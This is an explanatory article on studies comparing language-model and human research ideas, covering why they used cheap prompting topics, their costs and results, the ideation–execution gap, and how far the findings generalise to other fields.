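# Cheap-to-run topics in studies comparing AI and human research ideas, and how far the findings carry

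## Why studies comparing AI and human research ideas use cheap topics

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write research proposals. Since 2024, researchers have tested how good those proposals are by asking experts to score them and proposals from human scientists, without telling the experts which is which. In the best-known of these comparisons, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto of Stanford University took all their ideas from one small area of computer science, methods for wording the instructions given to a language model. They chose that area largely because a person can test such an idea fairly quickly and with very little computing. Much other research needs clusters of specialised chips, a laboratory or a mathematical proof, and findings about ideas that are quick and easy to test may or may not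 hold there.

### Ideas on paper and ideas carried out

In an ideation study, experts or automated measures judge research ideas as written proposals. In an execution study, someone carries the ideas out first, and reviewers judge the finished projects. The Stanford group has done both. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers turn ideas from the group's 2024 ideation study into working projects.

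An ideation study is quick, but its reviewers have to guess whether a method will work. One reviewer wrote that the worth of an AI proposal was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". An execution study provides those results, but someone has to run the experiments.

Both Stanford studies deal with prompting research, which studies methods that change how someone instructs or queries a language model, usually without training it. The standard example is chain-of-thought prompting, which Jason Wei and colleagues published in 2022. Suppose a family of three has 50 euros and buys tickets at 14 euros each, and a model has to work out how much is left. If the user asks for the answer alone, an older model may give a wrong number. With chain-of-thought prompting, the user first includes a few solved problems with the working written out. The model then writes its own working (three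 tickets cost 42 euros, and 50 minus 42 is 8) before the answer. The model itself doesn't change, so a test needs only a set of problems, access to a model and a short program that compares the two ways of asking.

Si and colleagues gave their human writers and their AI system the same sample proposal, which illustrates how little equipment such a project needs. The sample describes chain-of-verification, a published method for reducing false statements. The model answers a question, writes questions to check its answer, answers those separately, and writes a corrected version. In the example, a user asks for politicians born in New York. The model's first answer includes Hillary Clinton, but when it answers a check question it gives her birthplace as Chicago, so it leaves her out of the final answer. Each step is one more prompt to the same model. The experiment plan uses two existing datasets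 and three existing models, and requires no training.

### How the ideation study worked

Si and colleagues recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP, the branch of computer science that deals with human language) to write one idea each, and 79 to review ideas. Twenty-four people did both, so the study had 104 participants. The writers, most of them doctoral students, had ten days for the task and spent an average of 5.5 hours on it.

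Each writer picked one of seven topics that the authors had taken from the calls for papers of recent NLP conferences: bias, coding, safety, multilinguality, factuality, math and uncertainty. The topics were narrower than these labels suggest, because every topic description began with the words "novel prompting methods". A safety idea, for example, had to be a prompting method that made a model more robust against attacks or improved its security or privacy. Factuality was the most popular topic, chosen by 11 writers, while bias and math were chosen by four each.

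For each topic a writer chose, the researchers supplied an AI idea on the same topic. Without this matching, the model might have chosen safer topics than the people did, and reviewers would then have been scoring the choice of topic.

The AI ideas came from a program that the authors built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in June 2024 and now several generations old. For each topic, the program searched the literature and produced 4,000 short seed ideas. Removing near-duplicates left only about 200. The program expanded these into full proposals and ranked them in a tournament of pairwise comparisons, and the top-ranked proposals formed the AI group. Si picked a further group of 49 by hand from the same pool.

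In their survey of this literature, *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that the study's AI side sampled and searched extensively, while each person contributed one idea. The study therefore compares two whole procedures for arriving at a proposal, and does not directly estimate how the model's average output compares with a researcher's average idea.

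All proposals followed one template, from problem statement to step-by-step experiment plan, and a language model rewrote them in one style so that the phrasing would not reveal the author. Si then checked by hand that the human ideas had kept their content. Two to four reviewers scored each idea from 1 to 10 for novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality. They rated the AI ideas as more novel, but this lead disappeared once the ideas were carried out.

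### The authors' reasons for choosing prompting

Si and colleagues planned from the start to have people carry out the ideas. They noted that a research idea can be anything from a small trick to a programme that fills a doctoral thesis, and they needed ideas that a large group of people could write up on request and others could then execute. Prompting projects met those needs with minimal hardware. Prompting research had also been important, since chain-of-thought prompting had a major influence on how well language models perform.

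In their discussion, the authors raised a possible objection: "Why do you focus only on prompting-based research in NLP?" They answered that, for the sake of the next phase, they preferred ideas that need few resources and that people can execute relatively quickly. They expected the evaluation procedure to work in other fields, but added that "the conclusions could be different depending on the research fields".

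Si and colleagues repeated the point in the execution study and gave one further reason, that executors with varying technical backgrounds could take on prompting projects. They also noted that their findings might not extend to ideas that need complex modelling, large-scale data collection or large-scale training, or to ideas from domains outside AI.

These are good practical reasons. The authors argued that prompting research is worth studying and feasible to study, but not that it resembles the rest of science. Readers who want to apply the results elsewhere have to make that argument themselves.

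### Field, type of contribution and scale

People often speak of the studies' "narrow topic" as if it were a single limit. There are three, and they come apart.

All the ideas in the study are about NLP, and the authors recruited writers and reviewers who work in or near that field. Nobody in the study had to judge whether a proposal would seem new to a chemist or an economist.

Another is the type of contribution. The ideas propose a new method and an experiment that compares it with older methods. Si and colleagues excluded position papers (which argue for a view), survey papers and analysis papers (which examine how something behaves without proposing an improvement), saying that judging them tends to be very subjective. Their template includes analysis only as a fallback if the method fails. It also asks for datasets, models and metrics, which leaves no natural place for a theorem.

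The last limit is the scale of the projects. The review form defined feasibility as what a typical doctoral student in computer science could do in one to two months, with abundant paid access to commercial models but few of the graphics processors used to train models. The execution study then allowed three months, but the executors spent an average of 103 hours, less than three weeks of full-time work.

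The limit on scale affected both which ideas were kept and how some were tested. The idea-generating program discarded proposals that needed extensive manual labour or hardware beyond a typical academic lab. Some got through, and one reviewer objected to a plan to retrain BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. Si and colleagues later had people execute 24 AI projects. In six of them, the executor replaced a planned evaluation by human judges with an automatic one to save time and money, which changed part of what the experiment could show.

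Cost explains only the limit on scale. Analysis papers were excluded out of concern that judging them would be subjective, and the choice of field probably depended partly on whom three NLP researchers could recruit. How far the findings generalise therefore depends on type and field as well as scale. A study of how an existing model behaves can be as cheap as a prompting experiment and still be excluded as an analysis paper. A new method for training language models from scratch is in the right field and of the right type, but far too large. A trial of a drug candidate is in the wrong field and usually too large as well.

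### What it costs to carry the ideas out

The published pay rates allow a rough estimate of what each study paid its participants. In the execution study, 19 people worked an average of 112.6 hours each on human ideas and 24 people worked an average of 93.7 hours each on AI ideas, about 4,388 hours in total.

| Payment | Ideation study (2024) | Execution study (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or executing ideas | 49 ideas × $300 = $14,700 | 4,388 hours × $20 ≈ $87,800 |
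| Bonuses | 5 × $1,000 = $5,000 | 43 × $600 = $25,800 |
| Reviews | 298 × $25 = $7,450 | 181 × $50 = $9,050 |
| Total | about $27,000 | about $123,000 |

The execution total is a lower bound because it excludes the organisers' time, anything they paid the 23 people who joined but did not finish, and computing costs, which were reimbursed separately. Si and colleagues also reused the ideas and the first round of scores from the ideation study at no extra cost.

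The studies differ more in cost per idea than in total cost. The ideation study cost about $210 for each of its 130 distinct proposals, counting once the 17 AI ideas that were in both AI groups. The execution study cost about $2,850 for each finished project, nearly fourteen times as much.

Labour makes up more than 70 per cent of the execution bill, even at $20 an hour for projects that took about a hundred hours each. If each project had needed a year of full-time work, or about 2,000 hours, the whole budget would have covered the labour for only three, before any spending on computing or materials. Three projects are too few for a statistical comparison, and the authors described even their 43 as a modest sample. A group that wants to execute ideas and compare the results statistically on an academic budget has little choice but to choose something close to prompting research.

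### What other studies chose

If cost pushes researchers towards cheap topics, studies that stop at the written proposal should cover a wider range of topics. They do to some extent, although most stay within computing.

Lu and colleagues presented The AI Scientist, a system that produced whole papers on AI topics, in 2024. Its developers used a language model to judge the papers and did not compare the system with human experts. Si and colleagues found the same gap in several other idea-generation systems of that period, whose developers had compared them only with simpler prompting methods.

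Later work often uses published papers as the human side. AI Idea Bench, a 2025 test that Zhang and colleagues describe, gives a model a topic and background papers, then checks how well its ideas match a target paper. *AInstein* (2025) took problems from abstracts for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and had 20 AI researchers compare the published solutions with solutions from two models, GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral-24B. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), Zhong, Xu and colleagues had six language models write more than 90,000 proposals from literature up to 2025, then compared these with what researchers published in 2026.

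Outside computing, *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) reduces AI-generated and human-written economics papers to summaries of 120 to 150 words, so that readers can judge the idea apart from its execution. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), Chen, Pradhan and colleagues collected 70 one-page proposals from student teams that worked either with AI or with people only.

The table lists which of these had a human arm, meaning a group of ideas that people wrote for the same task.

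| Study or system | Topics | Comparison | Human arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024; history) | AI research | Scores from a language model | No |
| AI Idea Bench (2025) | AI research | 3,495 target papers | No |
| *AInstein* (2025) | AI research, including robotics and theory | Published solutions | No |
| *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) | Economics | Ideas taken from human papers | No |
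| Chen and colleagues (2026) | 20 questions in NLP and machine learning | Human–AI teams and all-human teams | Yes, but no AI-only ideas |
| Zhong and colleagues (2026) | Machine-learning systems, code generation, world models, automated research | Papers from 2026 | No |

The six studies are a small, hand-picked sample. Five of them stay within AI research, so the Stanford study's limit on field is common among them, but its limit to prompting is not. The topics in the table include robotics and world models (systems that learn to predict how an environment will change), where experiments can be expensive. Researchers could include these topics because nobody had to run the experiments. In two of the six studies, AI went beyond the proposal. The AI Scientist ran its own experiments, and the economics study took its AI ideas from whole AI-generated papers. *ScholarEval* (2025), a tool for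 assessing ideas, could likewise cover neuroscience, biochemistry and ecology as well as AI, because no one needed a laboratory to assemble its test set of 117 ideas.

The Stanford comparison is also rare, as none of the six compares ideas from AI alone with ideas that people wrote for the same task. Published papers are a harder standard in one respect, because their authors chose their own problems and had time to discard what failed. But comparing AI ideas with published papers is less controlled, because the model and the authors did not have the same instructions or deadline.

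Researchers have also built systems that propose new uses for existing drugs, and tested some of the proposals in the lab. According to Si and colleagues, these researchers verified only one or two AI-generated ideas at a time, too few to draw statistical conclusions about how good the systems' ideas are in general.

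## What the controlled trials on prompting ideas found

In the ideation study, reviewers gave the AI ideas an average novelty score of 5.62 out of 10 and the human ideas 4.86. All the AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-2024 model, so the scores may not apply to newer models.

Each idea counts once in both averages. Si and colleagues averaged the reviews of each idea, so that an idea with four reviews would not count twice as much as one with two, and then compared the 49 averages in each group. An asterisk in the table marks a statistically significant difference from the human ideas. After correction for multiple comparisons, a difference that large would arise less than 5 per cent of the time if the groups did not really differ.

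| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas picked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62* | 5.78* |
| Excitement | 4.56 | 5.18 | 5.45* |
| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | 6.41 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 |

The AI ideas also scored higher on novelty when Si and colleagues counted every review separately, and when they compared the scores each reviewer gave to AI and human ideas. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but the difference was not significant in any of the three analyses, and Si and colleagues thought their sample was too small to tell whether it was real.

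The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in the top 43 per cent of the ideas they had worked on before. The AI ideas therefore beat ideas that were roughly typical for these researchers.

Reviewers also disagreed a good deal. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half to pick the top and bottom quarter of ideas, and checked whether the other half agreed. The halves agreed 56.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. By the same measure, agreement was 71.9 per cent for reviews of finished papers on language models at ICLR 2024.

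### How much reviewers cared about feasibility

A correlation of 1 means two scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Reviewers' overall scores had a correlation of 0.854 with their scores for excitement and 0.725 with those for novelty, but only 0.097 with those for feasibility, which rated whether someone could carry out the idea.

The human ideas varied more in feasibility than in novelty, so a lack of variation doesn't explain why feasibility mattered less to the overall score. A likelier explanation is that the stakes were low. A prompting project that is somewhat hard to carry out may take a few more weeks, whereas a similar problem in a clinical trial could prevent the trial from happening. If low stakes are the reason, reviewers in a more expensive field would give feasibility more weight, and the AI ideas' lead in novelty would count for less.

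Some AI ideas were too demanding even for this setting. Si and colleagues told the model to consider feasibility, but they still list excessive resource demands among seven common failings of its ideas. The reviewer of the plan to retrain BLOOM expected it to need a large number of GPUs and to cause delays. Other reviewers objected to the labour, such as building a new dataset or having native speakers and cultural experts judge the output by hand.

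The human ideas tended to have the opposite weakness, staying closer to existing work and common datasets. Some writers seemed to prefer methods that would work over methods that would excite people. One reviewer did not expect a groundbreaking finding from a human idea but thought "it will probably work".

### What happened when people carried out the ideas

For the execution study, Si and colleagues asked each participant which of the seven topics they preferred, then randomly assigned them a human or AI idea from those topics, so nobody could pick the more promising proposals. Another 58 researchers, who did not know where the ideas had come from, reviewed the papers and code produced from the 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas.

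The ideation-execution gap is the change in an idea's review scores between the proposal and the finished project.

| Average score (1–10) | Human: before | Human: after | Human: change | AI: before | AI: after | AI: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.010 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.049 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.078 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.760 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.052 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.879 |
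| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.628 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.976 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. On the effectiveness scale, 3 means that a method mostly does no better than existing ones, and 5 means that it beats them in some tests but not others. Reviewers of the proposals had expected the AI methods to score somewhat above 5, but the finished projects averaged below 5. Neither group did well in absolute terms. An overall score of 4 means that the work is acceptable but not good enough for a major AI conference.

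After execution, the human ideas averaged higher on every measure, but none of the differences was statistically significant when each idea counted as one data point. When Si and colleagues counted all 181 reviews separately, the human ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall quality. That analysis treats the four or five reviews of each project as if they were independent, which overstates the evidence. Si and colleagues call the evidence mixed and say they lacked the statistical power to confirm their hypothesis of a difference in the final scores. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that the human ideas were better.

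Comparing each idea with its own earlier score gave a clearer result because ideas differ so much in quality. If a strong idea and a weak one both lose a point, that loss is easier to detect than a one-point difference between two groups that each contain strong and weak ideas.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The 24 executed AI ideas started with unusually high scores for expected effectiveness, averaging 6.00, compared with 5.48 for the AI ideas in the full ideation study (5.57 for those picked by hand). The executed human ideas started a little low, at 4.83 compared with 5.10. Because reviewers agree so little, part of a high first score is luck, which a second group of reviewers would not be expected to repeat. A rough correction is to measure both falls from the full-study averages, which gives a loss in effectiveness of about 1.4 points for the AI ideas and 0.3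 for the human ideas. The AI ideas still fall by about a point more, but the published difference is 1.8.

Careless execution is an unlikely explanation. The executors of AI ideas spent fewer hours on them, but reviewers rated both groups of projects about equally faithful to the original proposals (6.42 for AI ideas and 6.48 for human ideas), and both groups received the same average score for code quality.

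Si and colleagues attribute most of the gap to what reviewers could see. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that a method would work. Reviewers who saw the results could check this, and one gave an AI idea called Empathetic Cascading Networks a low score because it hardly improved on prompting the model for empathy. They also noticed missing comparisons and high running costs, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked.

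Scores given before the ideas were carried out also poorly predicted which ones would do well. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.172 for AI ideas and 0.022 for human ideas. AI ideas rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting after execution, with a correlation of −0.321. These figures are imprecise because there were only 24 AI ideas, but they give little support for using such scores to decide which projects deserve an expensive test.

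### Plans that were too expensive

The people carrying out the ideas could change the details of the experiment but not the proposed method. Their changes are the best evidence in either trial of how realistic the human and AI plans were, given the resources available.

In six projects, the executors replaced planned human judges with automatic scoring, and all six were based on AI ideas. If plans for human judges were equally common in both groups, all six would come from AI ideas only about 2 per cent of the time. The researchers found this pattern while sorting through the changes afterwards, so that figure is only a rough guide. They concluded that people were better at keeping their experiments feasible, although both the human writers and the model had been asked for ideas that someone could execute within three months.

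One of the six was Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting, which proposed that native speakers and cultural experts rate the model's answers. A reviewer of the proposal thought this "could be a major contribution". The project could not afford these ratings, so the executor used a language model as the judge instead. A reviewer of the finished paper complained that without human ratings it was hard to know whether the answers had improved.

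Si and colleagues repeated the comparison without the six ideas to check whether these substitutions had caused the gap. The average fall in effectiveness for AI ideas grew from 1.879 to 1.921, and the fall in overall score from 1.976 to 2.009. Both remained significantly larger than the falls for human ideas. The six ideas' scores had fallen slightly less than those of the other 18, so replacing unaffordable evaluations does not explain the gap in this study.

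Other AI plans needed changes for reasons other than cost. One relied on a set of ethical dilemmas that does not exist. In another, the executor removed a comparison with Monte Carlo dropout because that technique requires access to a model's internal workings, which commercial models don't allow. Executors changed the datasets 18 times for the 24 AI ideas and 11 times for the 19 human ideas. They more often had to fill in the exact wording of prompts for the human ideas. The average number of changes was similar, at 3.1 per AI idea and 2.9 per human idea.

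Executors could carry out almost all the ideas after such repairs. Of the 23 people who joined the study but did not finish, only one stopped because the idea was so vague that they would have had to invent the method themselves. The others left for personal reasons.

The execution study's reviewers did not score feasibility again, so there is no before-and-after comparison for the measure most directly related to cost.

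### Later checks on the trials

Si and colleagues published the execution study at ICLR 2026. No other group appears to have repeated either trial with new writers or executors, but several groups have since tested parts of the argument.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) tested whether a judge who sees only a written proposal can recognise an idea that researchers have developed through actual work. Li and Chen took early versions of 26 ideas from published papers. For each idea, they removed the results from the version that the researchers went on to carry out, then paired it with a rewrite that a language model had produced in one attempt. Another language model judged the pairs. It preferred the researchers' version for novelty in 19 pairs and the rewrite in three, but for feasibility it preferred the rewrite in 16 pairs and the researchers' version in eight.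 Overall, it rated the untested rewrite higher in ten of the 26 pairs.

The preference for rewrites on feasibility was not statistically significant, and nobody carried the rewrites out, so some may have been good ideas. Still, the judge tended to rate an untested plan as more feasible than one that researchers had already completed. This fits the Stanford finding that scores given to written ideas predict results poorly. The novelty result is the opposite of the 2024 study's, in which the AI ideas scored higher. The two are hard to compare because Li and Chen used a model as the judge and the human ideas came from projects that had already led to papers.

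In *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran the Stanford idea-generating program on two much newer models, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2. They replaced the prompting topics with 40 keywords from the computational, physical, life and social sciences. Three language models scored the ideas from 1 to 10. With GPT-5.4, the program's ideas were the most original of the five methods tested (7.16) and the least feasible (4.37). The idea-generating part of The AI Scientist, run on the same model and keywords, showed the reverse pattern, scoring 4.69 for originality and 7.90 for feasibility. With GLM-5.2, the Stanford program again came last for feasibility, at 3.40.

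Yu and colleagues changed the fields and the models together and had neither prompting topics nor human ideas for comparison, so this result doesn't show that AI ideas become less feasible outside prompting. Ideas from a single plain prompt to GPT-5.4 also scored 4.38 for feasibility, practically the same as those from the Stanford program. The large difference between methods on the same model suggests that feasibility depends heavily on how researchers set up the program. The judges are another weakness, because their originality scores correlated at only 0.36 to 0.38 with those of the experts in the Stanford study.

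An explicit budget may make proposals more feasible. *AlphaIdeaBench* (2026) has 100 research tasks, each with a fixed resource limit, and requires every proposal to include a plan for using those resources. Eight systems built on the same strong model all scored at or near the maximum for feasibility, while a weaker model lost points under the same conditions. Some of the poor planning in the 2024 ideas may therefore have come from the limitations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or its instructions. However, these are again scores for written plans, and a plan that appears to fit its budget may omit an expensive step.

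### Whether cheap topics revealed the gap or hid part of it

The Stanford group could hardly have discovered the ideation-execution gap without topics that were cheap to run. The AI ideas scored higher in the ideation study, and without finished projects nothing would have corrected that impression. The 43 projects were too few to settle which group's final results were better, but they were enough to show that the two groups' scores fell by different amounts. Three year-long projects for the same money could not have shown that difference.

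The data support this argument well, but they do not show that a similar gap exists in other fields. In economics, the AI-generated papers in *The Ideation Bottleneck* trailed human papers by more in idea quality (2.23 standard deviations) than in execution (0.90). That comparison has a different design and is not a replication, but it does show that AI ideas do not always start out ahead and then fall back.

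One can also argue that cheap topics hid the harm of bad planning. When an AI proposal asked for a panel of native speakers, the executor could switch to automatic scoring and finish the project. A biologist whose proposal depends on an unaffordable animal study may have no substitute, and a team training a large model might discover a flaw in the plan only after spending most of its budget. On this view, the Stanford studies underestimate the disadvantage of AI ideas in expensive fields, because executors repaired the worst plans at little cost.

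The trials support the first half of this argument. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed unaffordable experiments more often than the human writers, even with instructions to keep projects small. The trials provide no direct evidence for the second half, since neither group contained an expensive project. Leaving out the six altered ideas doesn't provide that evidence either. It shows that the substitutions did not produce the gap among projects where a substitute was available, but not what would have happened without one.

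Bad planning may not be the main problem with AI ideas in expensive fields. A reader can often spot an unaffordable experiment in a proposal, as the reviewer of the BLOOM idea did, and funders of expensive research usually check the budget before they pay. It is much harder to tell from a proposal whether a method will work, and most of the gap seems to have come from methods that worked less well than reviewers had hoped. If AI ideas in an expensive field had the same weakness, checking their budgets would not remove it, and each failure would cost far more than a prompting project.

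## How much seven topics can say about another field

In the ideation study, the ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored an average of 0.76 points higher on novelty than the human ideas. The 49 ideas behind each average come from only seven topics, all in prompting research. Those topics are a sample of seven for estimating the result on another prompting topic, but they cover only one field, so they provide little basis for estimating the result in chemistry.

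### Topics as the whole subject or as a sample

Statisticians can treat the seven topics as a fixed effect or a random effect. They are a fixed effect if the conclusions are meant to cover only those seven. A repeat of the study would then use the same topics, and the uncertainty comes only from which ideas and reviewers were included. If the seven stand in for a larger set, they are a random effect. A repeat might then use seven others, where the AI lead could be larger or smaller. Treating topics as random usually gives a wider margin of error, because the claim also covers topics the study didn't include.

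Psychologists have argued about this choice for half a century. Suppose a researcher times people as they read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and they read the nouns faster. A standard test over participants shows whether other people would probably also read those 20 nouns faster. It doesn't show whether nouns in general are faster to read, because a few unusually easy nouns could have produced the whole difference. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticized researchers for testing only whether their results would hold for other people, then writing as if they would hold for other words too. He called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

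The error can be large. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect and counted how often the usual tests found one anyway. In extreme cases the false-positive rate was at least ten times the intended rate, so a test designed to be wrong one time in 20 would be wrong at least half the time. But when words differed little from one another, the tests that allowed for differences between words were very conservative, so they could miss real effects.

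Clark's point applies well beyond words. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, cite studies of implicit attitudes that show participants photographs of particular Black and white people. The researchers want to learn about attitudes to groups, but they seldom account for the other photographs they could have picked. Yarkoni (2020), in *The generalizability crisis*, extends the complaint to tasks and research sites. He argues that psychologists routinely treat participants as a sample and almost everything else as fixed, then draw sweeping conclusions that their statistics don't support.

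Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, argue that researchers often misunderstood Clark, and that matching the materials across conditions greatly reduces the bias he described. Si and colleagues matched their human and AI ideas by topic, but this makes the comparison fair only within their seven topics. The AI lead could still be two points in one topic and zero in another, and the average would then be a poor guide to the lead in a new topic.

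### The interval for an eighth prompting topic

Three quantities determine how uncertain a forecast for a new topic is. The sampling variance of the average difference, s², reflects the limited number of ideas and reviews. The spread of the true differences between topics, τ (the Greek letter tau), is the standard deviation that would remain if each topic had unlimited ideas and reviewers. The number of topics is k. If the topics carry equal weight, and the new topic is of the same kind as the old ones, the variance of the forecast is

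s² + τ²/k + τ²

The term τ²/k accounts for the possibility that the seven topics, as a group, were unusually good or bad for the AI ideas. The last τ² accounts for the new topic's own difference from the average, which would remain even if we knew that average exactly.

The two average novelty scores that Si and colleagues report have standard errors of 0.20 and 0.18. Combined, these give a standard error of 0.27 for the difference, so s² is about 0.072. With topics as a fixed effect, the usual 95 per cent interval for the difference is 0.76 ± 1.96 × 0.27, or about 0.23 to 1.29.

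If τ is 0.5, meaning that a topic's true lead typically differs from the average by about half a point, then τ² is 0.25 and τ²/7 is 0.036. The total variance is 0.358, its square root is 0.60, and the interval for an eighth prompting topic runs from about −0.41 to 1.93. The study published no figure for τ, so 0.5 is an assumption, and the interval depends heavily on it.

| Assumed τ | Average lead over all prompting topics | Lead in an eighth prompting topic | Chance that AI ideas lead in the eighth |
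|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 to 1.29 | 0.23 to 1.29 | more than 99% |
| 0.25 | 0.20 to 1.32 | 0.02 to 1.50 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 0.12 to 1.40 | −0.41 to 1.93 | 90% |
| 1.0 | −0.15 to 1.67 | −1.40 to 2.92 | 75% |

The interval for a new topic includes zero once τ exceeds about 0.26. If τ is 0.5 and the differences follow a normal distribution, the AI ideas would still have about a nine in ten chance of a true lead in the next prompting topic. But the study couldn't be used to estimate the size of that lead with much confidence, or to rule out a topic where people do better.

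More ideas on the same seven topics would hardly narrow the interval. With unlimited ideas, s² would shrink to zero, but the interval would still run from −0.29 to 1.81. Allowing for the different numbers of ideas per topic, instead of weighting the topics equally, moves the ends of the interval by only about a hundredth of a point.

These intervals describe the true lead in a new topic. If a group tested that topic with, say, seven human and seven AI ideas, the lead it measured would vary much more, because an average of so few ideas is noisy. With τ at 0.5, the measured lead could fall anywhere between about −1.1 and 2.6 and still be consistent with the original study.

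### What the study reveals about the spread between topics

Si and colleagues accounted for the sampling of topics in an appendix, where they fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that can treat some factors as fixed and others as random. Their model let both the average score and the AI lead vary by topic, and it also allowed for differences between ideas and between reviewers. The estimated lead in novelty was 0.756, with a standard error of 0.331, and it remained statistically significant (p = 0.023). So the finding that AI ideas scored higher for novelty holds when the seven topics are treated as a sample of similar prompting topics.

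The larger standard error for novelty also gives a rough hint about τ. If the increase from 0.27 to 0.331 came entirely from differences between topics, τ would be about 0.5. But the same calculation gives an impossible negative τ² for expected effectiveness, because the model's standard error is 0.140, well below the 0.24 from the simple comparison. The model also differs from the simple comparison in other ways, such as adjusting for strict and lenient reviewers, so the increase for novelty may not be due to topics at all.

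Another appendix has a chart of every score by topic. Si and colleagues warn that most of the differences in it are not statistically significant, and that it gives only an intuitive impression of the trends. Most differences are not significant because each topic had few ideas. Bias and math had four in each group, and with scores this variable, the novelty difference for either topic has a margin of error of about plus or minus 1.8 points. Even factuality, with 11 ideas in each group, has a margin of about 1.1 points.

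If the true AI lead were identical in all seven topics, chance alone would still scatter the measured differences with a standard deviation of about 0.77. If the true lead varied across topics with a standard deviation (τ) of 0.5, the scatter would be about 0.92. Seven topics are too few to tell these two cases apart reliably. The group has released all its review scores, so anyone can refit the model and estimate τ directly, but the estimate will be imprecise. Even if each topic's true lead were known exactly, seven values with a standard deviation of 0.5 would be compatible with a τ from about 0.3 to 1.1.

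The finding of an ideation-execution gap has the same limitation and is based on fewer ideas. The 43 finished projects came from the same seven topics, so it is even harder to tell how much the gap varies between topics.

### Why the interval does not reach chemistry or model training

The formula works only if the new topic could have been one of the original seven. This condition is not quite met even for prompting topics, because Si and colleagues did not draw their topics at random. Still, a prompting topic such as summarisation or dialogue could easily have been on the list, unlike catalyst design or the training of new models.

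τ measures how much prompting topics differ from each other. A forecast for chemistry also needs the spread between fields, which a larger τ would not cover. If that spread is ω (omega), the variance for a topic in a new field is the old total plus 2ω², because the original field and the new one may each differ from the average field. The trial covered only one field, so its data can't be used to estimate ω. Any value would be a guess, and adding more prompting ideas would not improve it.

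The study also tested only one model, so its standard error doesn't account for differences between models. If a later trial in chemistry used a 2026 model and found a different gap between AI and human ideas, the field or the model could explain the difference. To separate the two, researchers would need to test the same model in both fields.

Some critics think it is a mistake to treat settings as a population to sample from. Lakens, Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2022), in *There is no generalizability crisis*, reply to Yarkoni that nobody can define the set of all possible ways to test a psychological concept, so nobody can sample from it. Their objection is strong here because no list of all research topics exists, and it is unclear whether "safety" and "the synthesis of antibiotics" would each count as one entry on it. They prefer established methods in which researchers state a general claim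 and then try to confirm or refute it. Under that approach, researchers would test in chemistry the claim that language models write more novel proposals than experts do, and a well-run trial there could count against the claim even if nobody defined τ.

This criticism weakens the formula as a description of science in general, but it doesn't justify extrapolating from prompting to chemistry. The prompting result can't replace a chemistry result, whether chemistry lies outside the sampled population or hasn't been tested.

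Donkin and colleagues (2021), in *Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories*, doubt that collecting more settings would be enough. They think generalisation comes from a theory of what the settings have in common, and that past observations are an especially poor guide when people's behaviour changes with their knowledge. The AI ideas' lead in novelty shows why a theory would help. The lead may arise because the model combines ideas from more papers than any person has read, in which case it should depend on how much of a field's knowledge is in writing. Or it may arise because the program wrote thousands of ideas and kept the best, while each person wrote one, in which case it should appear wherever the program can recognise a good idea. These explanations lead to different predictions about chemistry, and a trial confined to prompting topics can't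 show which is right.

### What would have to stay the same

At least four factors helped produce the prompting result, and a reader who wants to apply it to another field has to argue that they are similar there.

For the findings to carry over to another field, the model would need about as much information on that field as it had on prompting. That information comes partly from its training text and partly from the program around it. Si and colleagues' program searched for papers with computational experiments and showed the model a selection of their abstracts. They chose the program's ranking method by testing it on 1,200 papers about language models submitted to ICLR 2024, whose reviews are public. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted one 71.4 per cent of the time. Most scientific journals don't publish the reviews of papers they reject, so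 a team in another field would often have no comparable way to check the ranking.

The model's lead depends just as much on the human experts, so it can change even if the model stays the same. The writers in the trial had published 12 papers on average and rated their familiarity with their topic at 3.7 out of 5. Prompting was a young area in 2024, so none of them could have worked on it for decades. In an older field, experienced researchers may know many promising problems that nobody has written down, and their ideas would then be harder for a model to beat. But they may also stay close to what they know, which could make the model's ideas seem fresher by comparison.

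For the findings to carry over to another field, its reviewers would have to be about as good at judging proposals. Of the 79 reviewers, 72 had already reviewed for major AI conferences or journals, and they averaged 32 minutes per review. In 80 of the 298 reviews, they linked to existing papers to explain why an idea was not new. Even with that experience, they differed widely, and in the mixed-effects model for novelty, the variance between reviewers (0.80) was about twice the variance between ideas (0.41). A novelty score partly depends on how much of the earlier work a reviewer knows, so an old idea could more easily pass as new in a field with a century of scattered literature. Reviewers in some fields may also have an advantage that the reviewers of the prompting proposals lacked, because where theory is strong, an expert can sometimes see that a proposal violates a known law before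 anyone tests it.
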